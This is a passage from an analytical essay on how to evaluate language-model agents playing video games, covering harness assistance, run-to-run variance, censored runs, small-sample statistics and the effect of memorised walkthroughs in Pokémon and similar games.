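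The map also shows ledges and the player's position and direction. Karten and colleagues say that it contains only what a person could read off the screen, but they add in the appendix that it extends a little past the edge of the screen so the agent can plan ahead. The map includes no walkthrough or objectives, but it does distinguish floor from furniture, which earlier models could not do well enough to leave the bedroom.

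The minimal harness differed in other ways too. It advanced the emulator by 120 frames, about two seconds, at each step, whereas the competition's game kept running while the model generated its next action. It also had a few simple functions that returned facts such as the party's health.

A text map isn't enough without a capable model, though. Flash-Lite had the same map and reached only about 6 of the 31 milestones. Fable 5 had no text map, so its result is likely due to its being a newer model with much better vision, which Anthropic lists among its main improvements.

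The text map probably made much of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the models that scored zero, because they appeared within months of each other. For Fable 5, most of the difference must come from the model. A run of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Emerald without the text map would show how far this is right. Until then, the 98% is a result for a model with a reliable description of its surroundings, and the earlier statement that a harness is a "prerequisite for any progress" holds only for the models and set-up of the time.

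### Jev

The most recent win in the table was by Jev, which had a very different kind of help. Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. Jev is a decision model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, and a panel on its livestream shows the odds it gives to each option. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reports that it finished the game in under a week, while chatbots had been stuck for months.

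On the project's own page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen acknowledges another source of help, writing that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". He has a reason to emphasise the guide, since the line leads into an advertisement for his company Frigade, which sells an assistant that guides people through software. But if the line is accurate, Jev didn't have to work out the order of the game's objectives, which is a large part of what makes a long game hard.

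A system that picks from a list also needs other software to write the list, find a path to the chosen place and press the buttons. Each sensible option on the list is a piece of planning that a person or another program has already done. With only two or three reasonable choices each time, even a poor player might finish eventually. A good control would be a program that chooses at random from the same lists, with the same guide and the same coach. If that program also finished, but more slowly, Jev's contribution would be the time saved.

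Jev's run shows that such a combination can beat Pokémon Red quickly. It gives little evidence of how well Jev would play by itself, and its time of "under a week" isn't comparable with the months that Claude models spent in a harness with no guide.

### Testing the model or the whole system

People who want to know what language models can do tend to prefer a thin harness. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argues that with too much software around the models, one is "hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". Hershey took a similar view of his own project and deliberately avoided engineering the best possible harness, because he thought it would be easy to write a program that used Claude as one part and was better at beating the game. When a developer sees an agent get stuck and writes a tool to free it, the developer deserves some of the credit for the agent's next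 success.

The case against this is that a model can't play without a harness, so there is no bare model to test. Somebody has to decide how large the screenshot is, how much history to keep and whether the model may take notes. A commenter on the essay objects that Hershey's choices aren't special, and that getting so far with fairly light software is an achievement in itself. With a thin harness, scores also depend heavily on how well the model reads small, blocky pictures. A model that reasons well but can't tell a doorway from a wall gets the same low score as one that can't plan. Outside games, people mostly use models with tools, so a test of the whole system is closer to what they will experience.

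Both sides have a point, but "thin" and "thick" are too crude, because what the help does and who made it matter more. A text map makes up for weak vision but leaves the planning to the agent, while a list of objectives does some of the planning. A route finder that a person wrote beforehand is help, but one that Gemini wrote during a run is evidence of what Gemini can do, even if the two programs are nearly identical. By this standard, Gemini's Crystal run is better evidence of the model's ability than its first run on Blue, although the Crystal harness was no less complicated by the end.

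The best evidence for a claim about a model is therefore either success with very little help, as with Fable 5, or a comparison that tests several models in the same harness and each model in several harnesses. Such comparisons are affordable for the early game. Based on the medians in *Continual Harness*, three runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro in the minimal harness and three in each self-refining version would cost roughly $1,800 in total and take twelve days of play, or one day if run in parallel. Nobody has published such a comparison for a whole game.

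## How much do repeated runs of the same agent differ?

That estimate allows three runs for each version of the harness. Whether three are enough depends on how much runs of an unchanged agent differ. In the tests by Karten and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes over the same route in the same harness. If a developer had edited a prompt between the fastest and slowest of those runs, the edit would have seemed to make the run take about three times as long, or about a third as long, even if it had no effect.

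### Where the differences come from

Pokémon uses random numbers to decide whether a wild Pokémon appears, whether an attack hits and how much damage it does. Karten and colleagues describe walking around in Emerald as largely deterministic and battles as random. The game calculates each random number from the previous one, starting from a number called the seed. Fixing the seed fixes the whole sequence, but runs can still differ if the agent acts at different times, because the game moves along the sequence even when the player does nothing.

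As a simplified example, suppose the game generates a new number on each frame by multiplying the last one by 5, adding 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 16. A wild Pokémon appears if the number is below 4 when the character steps into the grass. Starting from 7, the sequence is 7, 6, 1, 8, 11. If an agent steps into the grass on the third frame, the number is 1 and it has to fight. If it arrives one frame later, a sixtieth of a second, the number is 8 and no Pokémon appears. The real generators are more complicated, but they depend on timing in the same way.

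If the emulator pauses while the model generates its response, the same buttons held for the same number of frames will reproduce the same game. However, the model probably won't press the same buttons, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates. Some providers let developers turn off this random sampling, but small rounding differences on the servers can still change which token is picked when the top candidates are almost equally likely. Once two runs differ by a single press, they reach later events on different frames, so starting from the same random seed no longer ensures the same random outcomes.

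The Hamburg team found that real-time play in the competition's evaluation script added an unpredictable delay between its agent's input and the game's response. The agent sometimes stopped short of its target, or walked past it and had to turn back. The team made the agent steadier by giving it a list of 38 milestones and places, showing which ones it had reached.

Small differences between runs can also grow. After a minor mistake in battle, weaker models in the PokéAgent tests often made further mistakes and lost games they could still have won. Notes can affect a run for even longer. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), an essay about the Claude livestream, recalls that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what the switches in Victory Road look like. The note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory, but another run might have kept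 it.

Sonnet's range reflects all of these causes, plus server speed, because the game kept running while the model thought. Separating them would take several runs from each of several starting positions, first with the game paused while the model thinks and then in real time.

### Opus 4.7 and the move Dig

When a single run succeeds, it's hard to know how much was luck. The clearest example is Opus 4.7's win in Pokémon Red, in which no member of its party ever knew Dig, a move that takes the party straight out of a cave. Earlier Claude models had used Dig when they were confused or desperate, which reset the cave's puzzles and lost them hours of progress. Opus 4.7 got the item that teaches Dig when its party was full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag.

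Two commenters on the essay disagree about how much this mattered. One calls Dig "kryptonite" for the Claude models and thinks Opus 4.7 was lucky to be rid of it. The other thinks Dig would have wasted time without ending the run, because Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road and quickly solved them again several times. The second view has better support, since Opus 4.7 lost its progress there more than once and recovered. But one run can't show how often the model would have used Dig to leave Victory Road. A direct test would start several runs at the entrance to Victory Road with Dig and several without it.

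Luck affected how long Opus 4.5 spent in Silph Co. It searched the building for weeks and, the few times it saw the key card, dismissed it as unimportant. Then, on another trip, it picked the card up for no obvious reason. It took 50,000 steps there in that run, but in another run it could have found the card on the first day or gone on searching for another month.

### Waiting times at chokepoints

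Suppose an agent keeps trying to get past an obstacle and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The probability that it first succeeds on attempt *n* is

P(*N* = *n*) = (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) × *p*

and the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ *p*. If *p* is 0.01, the average is 100, but few runs come close to it. Half of all runs succeed within 69 attempts. The middle 90% take between about 6 and 299, so an unlucky run can take 50 times as long as a lucky one with the same agent. If two runs face this obstacle, there is roughly an even chance that the slower one will need at least three times as many attempts as the faster one.

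By that standard, Sonnet's threefold range is unremarkable for a single obstacle. Over a whole route, good and bad luck should partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is about as large as the mean for one obstacle of this kind, but only a quarter of the mean for 16 equally hard and independent ones. Luck doesn't cancel out much if one obstacle takes most of the steps. Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 of its first 199,000 steps on the Cinnabar Mansion.

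One visit to the mansion is weak evidence of how many steps the agent needs on average to succeed there. If each step had the same small chance of success, as in the same model, a single wait of 112,000 steps would give a 90% confidence interval for the true average of about 37,000 to 2.2 million steps.

Real agents don't make identical attempts, because they take notes. An agent that searched 199 places in random order without repeating any would also need 100 attempts on average, but the middle 90% of its runs would take between 10 and 190. Good notes therefore reduce both the spread and the average. Bad notes can increase both, and the essay describes Opus 4.5 in the mansion as constantly making mistakes and writing them down.

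### What can three runs prove?

If agent A reaches a badge in 400, 500 and 600 steps, and agent B in 900, 1,000 and 1,100, every run by A is faster than every run by B. A permutation test calculates how often a result at least this extreme would occur if the agents were equally good and the labels A and B were therefore arbitrary. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six results belong to A. In one of them A has the three fastest runs, and in another it has the three slowest. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

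| Runs per agent | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per agent, a two-sided permutation test can't give a *p*-value below 0.10, however large the gap between the agents. A *t*-test on the same six results gives about 0.004, but it assumes that results follow a bell curve, and waiting times at a chokepoint have a long tail of very slow runs.

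In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness at least three times. Where there were exactly three runs, no single comparison could pass the permutation test. Gemini Pro's 78-point lead over Flash-Lite in the minimal harness is still probably not due to chance. But three runs can't establish Flash's three-point gain from an inherited harness, especially since Flash's results with the other self-refining versions varied widely.

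Comparing many agents makes false alarms more likely. Five models form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

### Runs that never reach the milestone

Some runs end before the agent gets to the milestone. The obvious way to handle these censored runs is to leave them out and average the rest, but this can hide most of the difference between two agents. Suppose one agent gets past an obstacle with probability 1% per attempt and another with probability 0.5%, and the evaluator stops each run after 100 attempts:

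| | 1% per attempt | 0.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| True average number of attempts | 100 | 200 |
| Runs that succeed within the budget | 63% | 39% |
| Average attempts in successful runs | 42 | 46 |

The second agent is half as good, but its successful runs look almost as quick because only quick runs can count as successful. Both averages are also far below the true averages.

The simplest remedy is to report the share of runs that reached the milestone within a fixed budget, here 63% and 39%. Reporting this share for several budgets helps, since one agent may be ahead after 500 steps and behind after 5,000. A survival curve shows the share of runs that, after each step, still haven't succeeded. Medical researchers use these curves when some patients leave a study early.

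If all runs have the same budget, the curve only requires counting. If they stopped at different points, the Kaplan–Meier method uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each success, it multiplies the current estimate by the share of the remaining runs that didn't succeed at that moment. Here is an invented example with five runs:

| Step | Runs still going | Event | Estimated share not yet successful |
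|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | One succeeds | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 400 | 4 | One runs out of money | 0.80 |
| 500 | 3 | One succeeds | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 900 | 2 | One succeeds | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 1 | The last one hits the limit | 0.27 |

Treating the run that ended at step 400 as a failure would have given 0.40 instead of 0.27.

The method assumes that the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the agent's prospects. Opus 4.5's run comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. The agent was stuck in Victory Road, but the run ended because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two weeks later and the livestream started again. Hu's early trial with a small model doesn't meet it, since Hu abandoned the trial because the agent was stuck. A limit announced in advance avoids the problem, provided the results use the same unit as the limit. The Emerald runs in *Continual Harness* lasted 24 hours,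 but one of the charts measures progress in button presses. An agent that thinks for longer would reach the time limit after fewer presses, so its line could end early even if it played well.

Stopping at the first success biases the estimate in the other direction. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run, on its third attempt, after coming close on its first. The observed success rate is 33%, but if nothing changed between the attempts and the plan was to stop after a win, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 84%. If testing always stopped at the first win, an agent that wins 10% of its games would appear on average to win 26%. The win does prove that Astra can beat NetHack, which was the more interesting question because, as far as Kenny could tell, no language-model agent had done so before.

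### What medians and ranges hide

Medians handle some censored runs well, since a run that never finishes simply counts as slower than the rest. But they can hide failures. In this invented example, the evaluator stops each run after 2,000 steps:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in each run | 300, 400, 500, stopped, stopped | 700, 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 |
| Median | 500 | 900 |
| Average of finished runs | 400 | 900 |
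| Average, counting stopped runs as 2,000 | 1,040 | 900 |
| Share finished | 60% | 100% |

Agent A has the better median but fails in two out of five runs. It would be the better choice for someone who can run several copies and keep the first to finish. Agent B would be better for someone who needs a result from a single run.

With three runs, the median is the result of the middle run. *Continual Harness* also shows each run as a faint line behind the median, so readers can see the scatter. *The PokeAgent Challenge* charts the average and the fastest and slowest runs for each of its five models. This range doesn't show whether Sonnet's other runs were mostly near 7 hours or mostly near 20.

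Ranges also grow with the number of runs. At the obstacle with an average of 100 attempts, the fastest and slowest of three runs would typically need around 33 and 183 attempts. With ten runs, they would need about 10 and 293. An agent with more runs will therefore look less reliable, so ranges are comparable only if the number of runs is the same. With five or ten runs per agent, an evaluator could easily report every result instead.

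### When do shared seeds help?

Giving two agents the same seeds can make a comparison more precise. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

If the same seeds tend to be easy for both agents, the agents' scores have a positive covariance and the difference between them varies less. When both agents have the same variance and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, sharing seeds halves the variance of the difference, so half as many runs give the same precision. If the correlation is zero, sharing seeds doesn't improve precision.

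Fixing the random seed probably has almost no benefit over a long run of Pokémon, since the agents soon reach the same events on different frames. Seeds are more useful in Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player climbs a tower, fights monsters with a growing deck and starts again after dying. Its seed fixes the map layout whatever the player does.

*sts-rl-agent* is a small program, not a language model, trained to make the decisions between fights. Its developer compared it with a simpler set of rules on the same 50 seeds, which it hadn't seen in training, and used the same search program for the fights in both cases. The trained program won seven games (14%) and the rules won three (6%). The lowest *p*-value a paired test could give for these results is 0.125, which would require the trained program to have won all three of the games that the rules won, plus four more. The difference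 in average floor reached, 42.5 against 31.2, is stronger evidence because it reflects how far each got in every game, including the losses.

Shared seeds have to stay hidden from the agents, because an agent that knew the seed and the generator could calculate which cards were coming. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f states explicitly that the Slay the Spire engine described there doesn't know the seed. A fixed set of seeds can also leak gradually if a developer keeps adjusting a harness until it does well on those games.

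### Repeated sampling at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs two game benchmarks with very different sampling plans. In one of them, SpireClimb, language models play Slay the Spire. Each game ends in a win or a loss, and the score is the share of games won. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports win rates above 90% at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the leading results at the hardest setting as 20% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for GPT-6 Astra.

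A win rate is easy to understand, but each game adds only one win or loss. With 100 games per model, the difference between 20% and 17% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 2,600 games per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap, but far fewer to distinguish either model from the others, which won almost none of their games. Even for 8e9f's engine, which won 90 of 100 games at a very high difficulty, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 83% to 94%.

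Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a fairly obscure board game to test whether models learn from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three recent models do. Each sample consists of ten playthroughs. The model can use the first eight to explore and take notes, and its score is the better of the last two. Epoch AI repeats this sequence five times per model and publishes 90% confidence intervals.

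The confidence interval should treat the five samples, not their 50 playthroughs, as independent results. Each sample has ten playthroughs, and the notes carry over from one to the next, so a bad strategy adopted in the second can affect the remaining eight.

The number of samples per model has changed with the budget. The first version used one to three, a revision in July 2026 raised this to at least ten, and Epoch AI cut it to five in September to make room for other experiments. With the same scatter, a 90% *t*-interval from five samples is about 64% wider than one from ten. Epoch AI also dropped sequences of 18 playthroughs because they cost much more and made little difference.

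Scoring only the better of two playthroughs favours inconsistent players. A player who is equally likely to achieve 10 or 14 objectives each time averages 12, but the better of two attempts averages 13, while a player who always achieves 12 still scores 12. Epoch AI scores people and models the same way, so the rule doesn't obviously favour either. For a while it also ran each model with two settings for context compaction and kept the higher score, which raises the expected result slightly even when the settings are equally good.

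Two of the 15 participants in the human comparison dropped out early, and Epoch AI excluded them. If they left because they were doing badly, the human average is too high. Participants could also finish before the tenth playthrough, but they had to announce beforehand that their next two would count, so they couldn't quit right after a lucky game and use it as their score.

### Starting from a saved position

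Repeating a whole Pokémon game is rarely practical. In a reply to a comment, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* calls the game "too long and expensive to run" as a rigorous benchmark. Individual battles are much more practical to repeat, but in the PokéAgent competition the most accurate rating required at least 250 of them. At GPT-5.2's price of about $1.25 per battle, 250 battles cost about $312, roughly as much as two 24-hour runs of Gemini Pro on Emerald. Four rating methods agreed on the top three agents, which had all played at least 250 battles, but disagreed about the lower places.

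An emulator makes a compromise possible, because it can save a game's complete state and reload it any number of times. An evaluator could save the game at the entrance to the Cinnabar Mansion and give each agent 20 one-hour attempts. This would cost around $180 per agent, based on about $9 an hour for Gemini Pro in the minimal harness. That is less than a single 24-hour run from the beginning, and all of it would be spent on the part of the game where agents differ most.

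The saved state includes the state of the random number generator. If every run starts from the same save and the game pauses while the model generates a response, the same button presses will always have the same result, so 20 runs may share a lucky or unlucky opening. Letting the game idle for a random number of frames before the agent's first move fixes this.

It's harder to decide what the agent should know. An agent that has played for 30,000 steps has notes about where it has been, while one that starts at the mansion has none. Evaluators could give every agent the same short handover document, but this wouldn't test whether an agent can write a good one itself. They also have to choose a team. If the saved game comes from a run by Claude, all agents inherit Claude's choices, such as whether any Pokémon knows Dig. Using saved games from several agents would reduce this bias.

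Short segments also leave out the consequences of earlier decisions, which are a large part of the reason for using long games, and multiplying the segments' pass rates doesn't account for them. An agent that passes each of ten segments 90% of the time would finish the whole game about 35% of the time if the segments were independent. The true rate could be higher, because the same strong team helps in every segment, or lower, if the saved teams are better than the ones the agent builds itself. A few complete runs would show how far off the estimate is.

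## How much comes from memorised walkthroughs?

Repeated runs average out luck, but not an advantage that all the runs share. Fans have published maps, guides and wikis for the first Pokémon games since the 1990s, and language models learn from text like this. Researchers use the term contamination for knowledge of a test that a model picked up during training. With exam questions, this usually means the model has already seen the answers. In a game, it's harder to tell how much contamination helps, because a player with a complete walkthrough still has to carry out the steps.

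### What a walkthrough helps with

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Work it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the story | The shop clerk in Viridian City has a parcel for Professor Oak | Working out what to do next |
| Item locations | A vending machine on a department store roof sells the drink that thirsty guards want | Searching buildings and talking to everyone |
| Map layout | Viridian City is north of the first town | Exploring |
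| Battle rules | Water moves do double damage to fire Pokémon | Losing battles to find out |
| Controls | To leave the first room, stand on the carpet and press down | Trying things at random |

Ashok and colleagues use the guards as an example because the solution is arbitrary. A new player has to find it by exploring, but GPT-5 knew it before the game began. The carpet example comes from a commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokemon*, who couldn't get out of that room at age eight or nine.

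An agent can't work out which button to press from this knowledge alone. It also has to see where its character is standing, what the character is facing and whether a menu is open. Ashok and colleagues test these skills more directly with 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games. Each task starts from a saved position, has a goal such as "Buy one Antidote" and allows 75 button presses, so knowing the plot hardly helps. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, completed 39% in Pokémon Red and 72% in Bomberman Pocket, which surely has far fewer guides. The tasks differ in difficulty, but the model's success doesn't depend only on how famous a game is.

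Remembered knowledge can also be wrong. *SpeedrunBench* mentions that Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for tea to give the guards, which is the solution in the remakes, when its version of the game required a drink from a vending machine. An open model from Alibaba that Hu tried in Pokémon Crystal misidentified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory, although Crystal opens in a different region.

### The FireRed replication

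Hu set up the FireRed run to check Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could finish the game from screenshots. Using only screenshots and its own notes, Fable 5 beat Brock on July 13, 2026, after 1,785 turns and at a cost of $65.40. When it reached the 2,000-turn cap, it was on Route 3 with three Pokémon, and the run had cost $73.50.

Hu then read the model's reasoning. Its notes from turn 78 already included a plan to fetch Oak's Parcel, which the shop clerk didn't hand over until turn 219. The model also wrote "Viridian" 304 times, although the screen showed only the Chinese name. It had been told not to rely on remembered knowledge.

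Another of Hu's examples is less reliable. At turn 1,725, the model identified its opponent as the boy on Route 3 who talks about his shorts, and tried to recall his team. But the player can't enter Route 3 until they beat Brock, which Hu dates to turn 1,785. Either one of the turn numbers is wrong or the model mistook another trainer for the one it remembered.

The replication is a single run by one person, and it ended about a tenth of the way through the game. Hu calls finishing the game "a budget question, not a capability question", but the run can't show this because it stopped before Mt. Moon, Silph Co. and Victory Road. The budget is also unclear. The in-game clock advanced by about 19 minutes, and at that rate a 25-hour game would take roughly 158,000 turns and cost $5,800. Hu later estimated that the run covered 2.5 to 3 hours of human play, which would put a full game at no more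 than 20,000 turns and about $735. Hu also says the game never paused while the model was thinking, but this is doubtful because the session lasted almost seven hours and the clock advanced by only about 19 minutes.

The parcel proves that Fable 5 knew the story in advance. It doesn't show how many turns that knowledge saved, since a newcomer who walked into the shop would have received the parcel anyway. Estimating the saving would require testing the same model in a game it doesn't know.

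### The same model in other games

Hu has now tried several games and models in much the same harness:

| Game | Model | Turns | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | Fable 5 | 2,000 | First badge at turn 1,785, then Route 3 |
| Sapphire | Fable 5 | 2,000 | First badge at about turn 1,110, then the second gym leader's door |
| Crystal | Fable 5 | 763, over three attempts | Never crossed the first route |
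| Team Rocket Edition | Fable 5 | 2,000 | Middle of the first mission |
| FireRed | Kimi K3 | 1,999 | Viridian Forest, before the first badge |

Team Rocket Edition is a fan-made game in which the player joins the villains of the official games and rises through their ranks. It came out in January 2026, so Fable 5's training data is very unlikely to have included a guide to it. Hu estimates in *The Brave Wanderer* that a person would need 40 to 60 minutes to get as far as Fable 5 did. Measured by human playing time, the model got 2.5 to 4.5 times as far in FireRed in the same number of turns.

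The model also behaved differently. It described itself as blocked 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed, and recorded repeated dialogue 34 times, compared with 6. The screen repeated only slightly more often (11% of the time, compared with 8%), so the agent wasn't simply stuck in a loop.

At turn 456, the model reached what it called a "PokeCenter-like building" but kept walking east. At turn 1,570, it received a quest involving a chef in that Pokémon Center. It went back to the Team Rocket base instead, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the town might be. Part of the problem was that the model lost track of places it had already seen. In FireRed, a map remembered from training could have hidden the same weakness.

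Hu acknowledges that progress may also have been slow because the game itself is harder, since its warehouse maze is much more difficult than the opening of FireRed. Chance could also account for a lot of the slow progress, because Hu has only one run of each game.

The harness had probably changed as well, although Hu describes it as the same. After the July run, Hu replaced a checklist for the notes with a blank page, as described in *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*. By the August run in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, the advice to press only one to five buttons at a time was also gone. These changes are unlikely to have slowed the model down, because it won its first badge in Sapphire much sooner than in FireRed. But they affect the cost comparison. The Team Rocket run cost $113.44, which is 54% more than FireRed but only 21% more than Sapphire, where the model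 again wrote down much of the route in advance. Longer notes, rather than the unfamiliar game, may therefore account for part of the extra cost.

Fable 5 made less progress in Crystal than in any other game, even though Crystal is famous, so familiarity alone doesn't explain its results. It correctly treated ledges as one-way, searched for gaps and recorded its failures, but never found a way through. Hu attributes this to the model having only a rough memory of Crystal's region.

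The Kimi K3 run uses the same game with a different model. Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* reports that Kimi also predicted that the clerk would hand over Oak's Parcel, but didn't know whether the laboratory was to the north or the south. After 1,999 turns, Kimi had got about as far as Fable 5 had by turn 700. Kimi spent roughly 470 of those turns on a detour to redo the parcel errand, after dropping the delivery from its notes. Without the detour, it would still have been about half as fast as Fable 5. This fits the idea that knowing the map helps more in the opening than knowing the plot. However, Kimi may also be worse at reading the screen, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

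### GameBoyWorlds

Ashok and colleagues measured what models know before letting an agent play. They wrote 100 short questions about progress through each of four games: the official Red and Crystal, and the fan-made Brown and Prism, which use the same engines with new regions and stories. The models had no access to the web. These are the shares they answered fully correctly:

| Game | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
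|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 97% | 92% | 60% | 100% |
| Crystal (official) | 93% | 94% | 61% | 100% |
| Brown (fan-made) | 8% | 13% | 8% | 29% |
| Prism (fan-made) | 16% | 15% | 16% | 29% |

The official questions may be somewhat easier, but a few easy questions can't explain gaps of 71 to 83 points for the three strongest models. One official question asks which move lets the player cross water, and the answer is the same in most Pokémon games. The models, especially GPT-5.6 Sol, can also answer some questions about the fan-made games.

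Hu wondered whether Anthropic had trained its model specifically on Pokémon, since the company uses the game as a public showcase. In the quiz, however, models from OpenAI and Google knew Red about as well as Claude Opus 5 did, so ordinary web text seems enough to explain its knowledge. Hu also suggested that Fable 5 failed in Crystal because its memory of that game was vaguer. The quiz gives some reason to doubt this, as Opus 5 did almost as well on Crystal as on Red, but it didn't include Fable 5 and asked mainly about the story rather than map details such as the position of every ledge.

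Ashok and colleagues then had an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash play all four games. Its harness built a map and a store of facts from the screen, without reading the game's memory. In Red, on the first frame, the agent planned to walk out of town to trigger the scene with Professor Oak. Within 100 rounds of its main loop, it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten the rival, collected the parcel and returned to the laboratory, reaching six of the 12 milestones in *Orak*. In Brown, it walked in and out of houses in the first town and never got a Pokémon. Similarly, it got its first Pokémon early in Crystal but never got one in Prism.

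The plan on the first frame is direct evidence of recall. The difference in progress is harder to attribute to recall, because the openings aren't equally hard. In Red, Oak stops the player at the edge of the first town, so even an agent that wandered out by accident would soon have a Pokémon. In Brown, the player has to reach the next town to meet the professor. Ashok and colleagues also don't report how the results varied across runs.

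Knowledge alone didn't get the agent far in Pokémon Red either. When it returned to the laboratory, it forgot it already had a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another.

GameBoyWorlds holds out some games for its short tasks. An agent may practise on one game in a series, such as Pokémon Red, and then face tasks in another, such as Crystal. This tests whether practice carries over, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because the held-out games are commercial releases that may be described in models' training data.

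Ashok and colleagues tested whether an agent can write its own guide. They trained a small program to seek out unfamiliar screens, had Gemma 4 31B turn the most surprising episodes into written advice, and gave Gemma this advice during the tasks. Its average score rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. In Bomberman Pocket, which it hadn't practised on, its score rose from 72% to 88%, but in Crystal it fell by about a sixth. Another method, training the model on practice attempts it had judged successful, cut the average to 22.6%, possibly because many of those judgements were wrong. So far, these agents can't reliably write their own replacement for a missing walkthrough.

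### Pokémon and Tuxemon, Mario and SuperTux

*SpeedrunBench* pairs famous games with open-source games of the same type, which should be rarer in training data. Tuxemon, like Pokémon, is a role-playing game about collecting and fighting monsters. In this part of the benchmark, the agent receives a complete list of inputs that reaches the first gym, rather than playing live. It has 200 turns to edit the list to make it faster and find out whether the new version works.

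*SpeedrunBench* tested ten models on both Pokémon and Tuxemon. In Pokémon, every model found at least one faster version, but none saved more than 1% of the time. In Tuxemon, GLM 5.3 saved 6.9% and Grok 4.6 saved 5.9%, while four models never submitted a version that reached the gym. The rank correlation between the two games was −0.18, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The paper concludes that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one, and considers this consistent with contamination.

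That conclusion relies heavily on one correlation. With ten models, a correlation of −0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.5. The models' ranking in Pokémon may also be nearly arbitrary, because all ten finished within 1% of the starting time. The starting lists also came from different runs, so one may have contained more mistakes that were easy to fix.

A more basic problem with using this pair to measure memory is that the starting list already contains a working route to the gym. Even an agent with no knowledge of Tuxemon doesn't need to discover the way, which is the part of play where a walkthrough should help most.

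SuperTux, an open-source counterpart to Super Mario, is a better test because some agents had to build their lists from scratch. GLM 5.3 did so in both SuperTux and Super Mario Land. It needed 2,087 frames for the SuperTux level, roughly 20% to 30% more than the human record, and 4,113 for the Mario level, roughly 80% more. If memory were decisive, one would expect it to come closer to the record in Mario than in SuperTux.

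The pattern reverses for GLM 5.2 in a setting where agents started from a working list and could test many versions per turn. It came within 3% of the record in Super Mario Land but stayed 29% above it in SuperTux. But it tested 220,000 versions of the Mario run, while the SuperTux runs were limited to 40,000. Neither comparison isolates the effect of memory, because the games also differ in difficulty, starting lists or the number of attempts.

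### Does recalled knowledge count?

How much memorised walkthroughs matter depends on what the result is supposed to prove. Contamination is a serious objection to a claim that an agent worked out how to get past the thirsty guards, because the agent may have already known the answer. The same is true of claims that a model can explore an unfamiliar world. Evidence from Brown, Prism and Team Rocket Edition suggests that such claims are too generous when they are based on Red or FireRed. Nobody can yet say by how much, and Hu's remark that Fable 5 owes "half its credit" to guides is a guess.

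But models also have to use their knowledge correctly over thousands of steps, and they haven't always been able to. Claude 3.0 Sonnet failed to leave the first house in Pokémon Red, even though guides to the game were just as plentiful then. *Research Notes*, which describes tests of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Red, reports that Claude 3.7 was "awful" at using a navigation tool because it couldn't tell which tile was which. It also forgot Pokémon Centers it had seen. Letting the models attach permanent labels to places on the map helped only a little at first.

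Since then, models have become much better at turning knowledge of the game into progress. This skill also matters outside games, because people often ask models to do tasks that manuals already describe. The improvement from Claude 3.0 Sonnet to Fable 5 is therefore still meaningful despite contamination, though contamination limits what kind of improvement the results can show.

A better experiment would allow for how hard each game is by timing people who know neither of them:

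memory factor = (agent's turns in new game ÷ agent's turns in famous game) ÷ (newcomers' time in new game ÷ newcomers' time in famous game)

Suppose an agent needs 2,000 turns for the opening of FireRed and 8,000 for the opening of a fan-made game, while people new to the games need three hours and six hours. The fan-made game takes the agent four times as many turns but takes people only twice as long, which leaves a factor of two that memorised walkthroughs might explain. This is an estimate, because a maze can be harder for a model than for a person for reasons unrelated to memory.

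Hu plans a more tightly controlled test, in which the model plays FireRed with the same graphics and rules but a rearranged map. The screen would be about as hard to read, but what the model remembers about the map would be wrong. If it kept walking north to look for Viridian City, it could score worse than a model that had never heard of the place. A third version, with the rearranged map and new names and pictures, would help separate the effect of being misled from the effect of not knowing the way.

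## What do the runs show about planning and memory?

On Hu's rearranged map, an agent would have to notice that something it remembers is wrong and change its plan. Agents also have to do this on the normal map, because they pick up false beliefs as they play. If an agent doesn't correct them, its character may wander around the same rooms for days. But at least four different problems can look like that from the outside:

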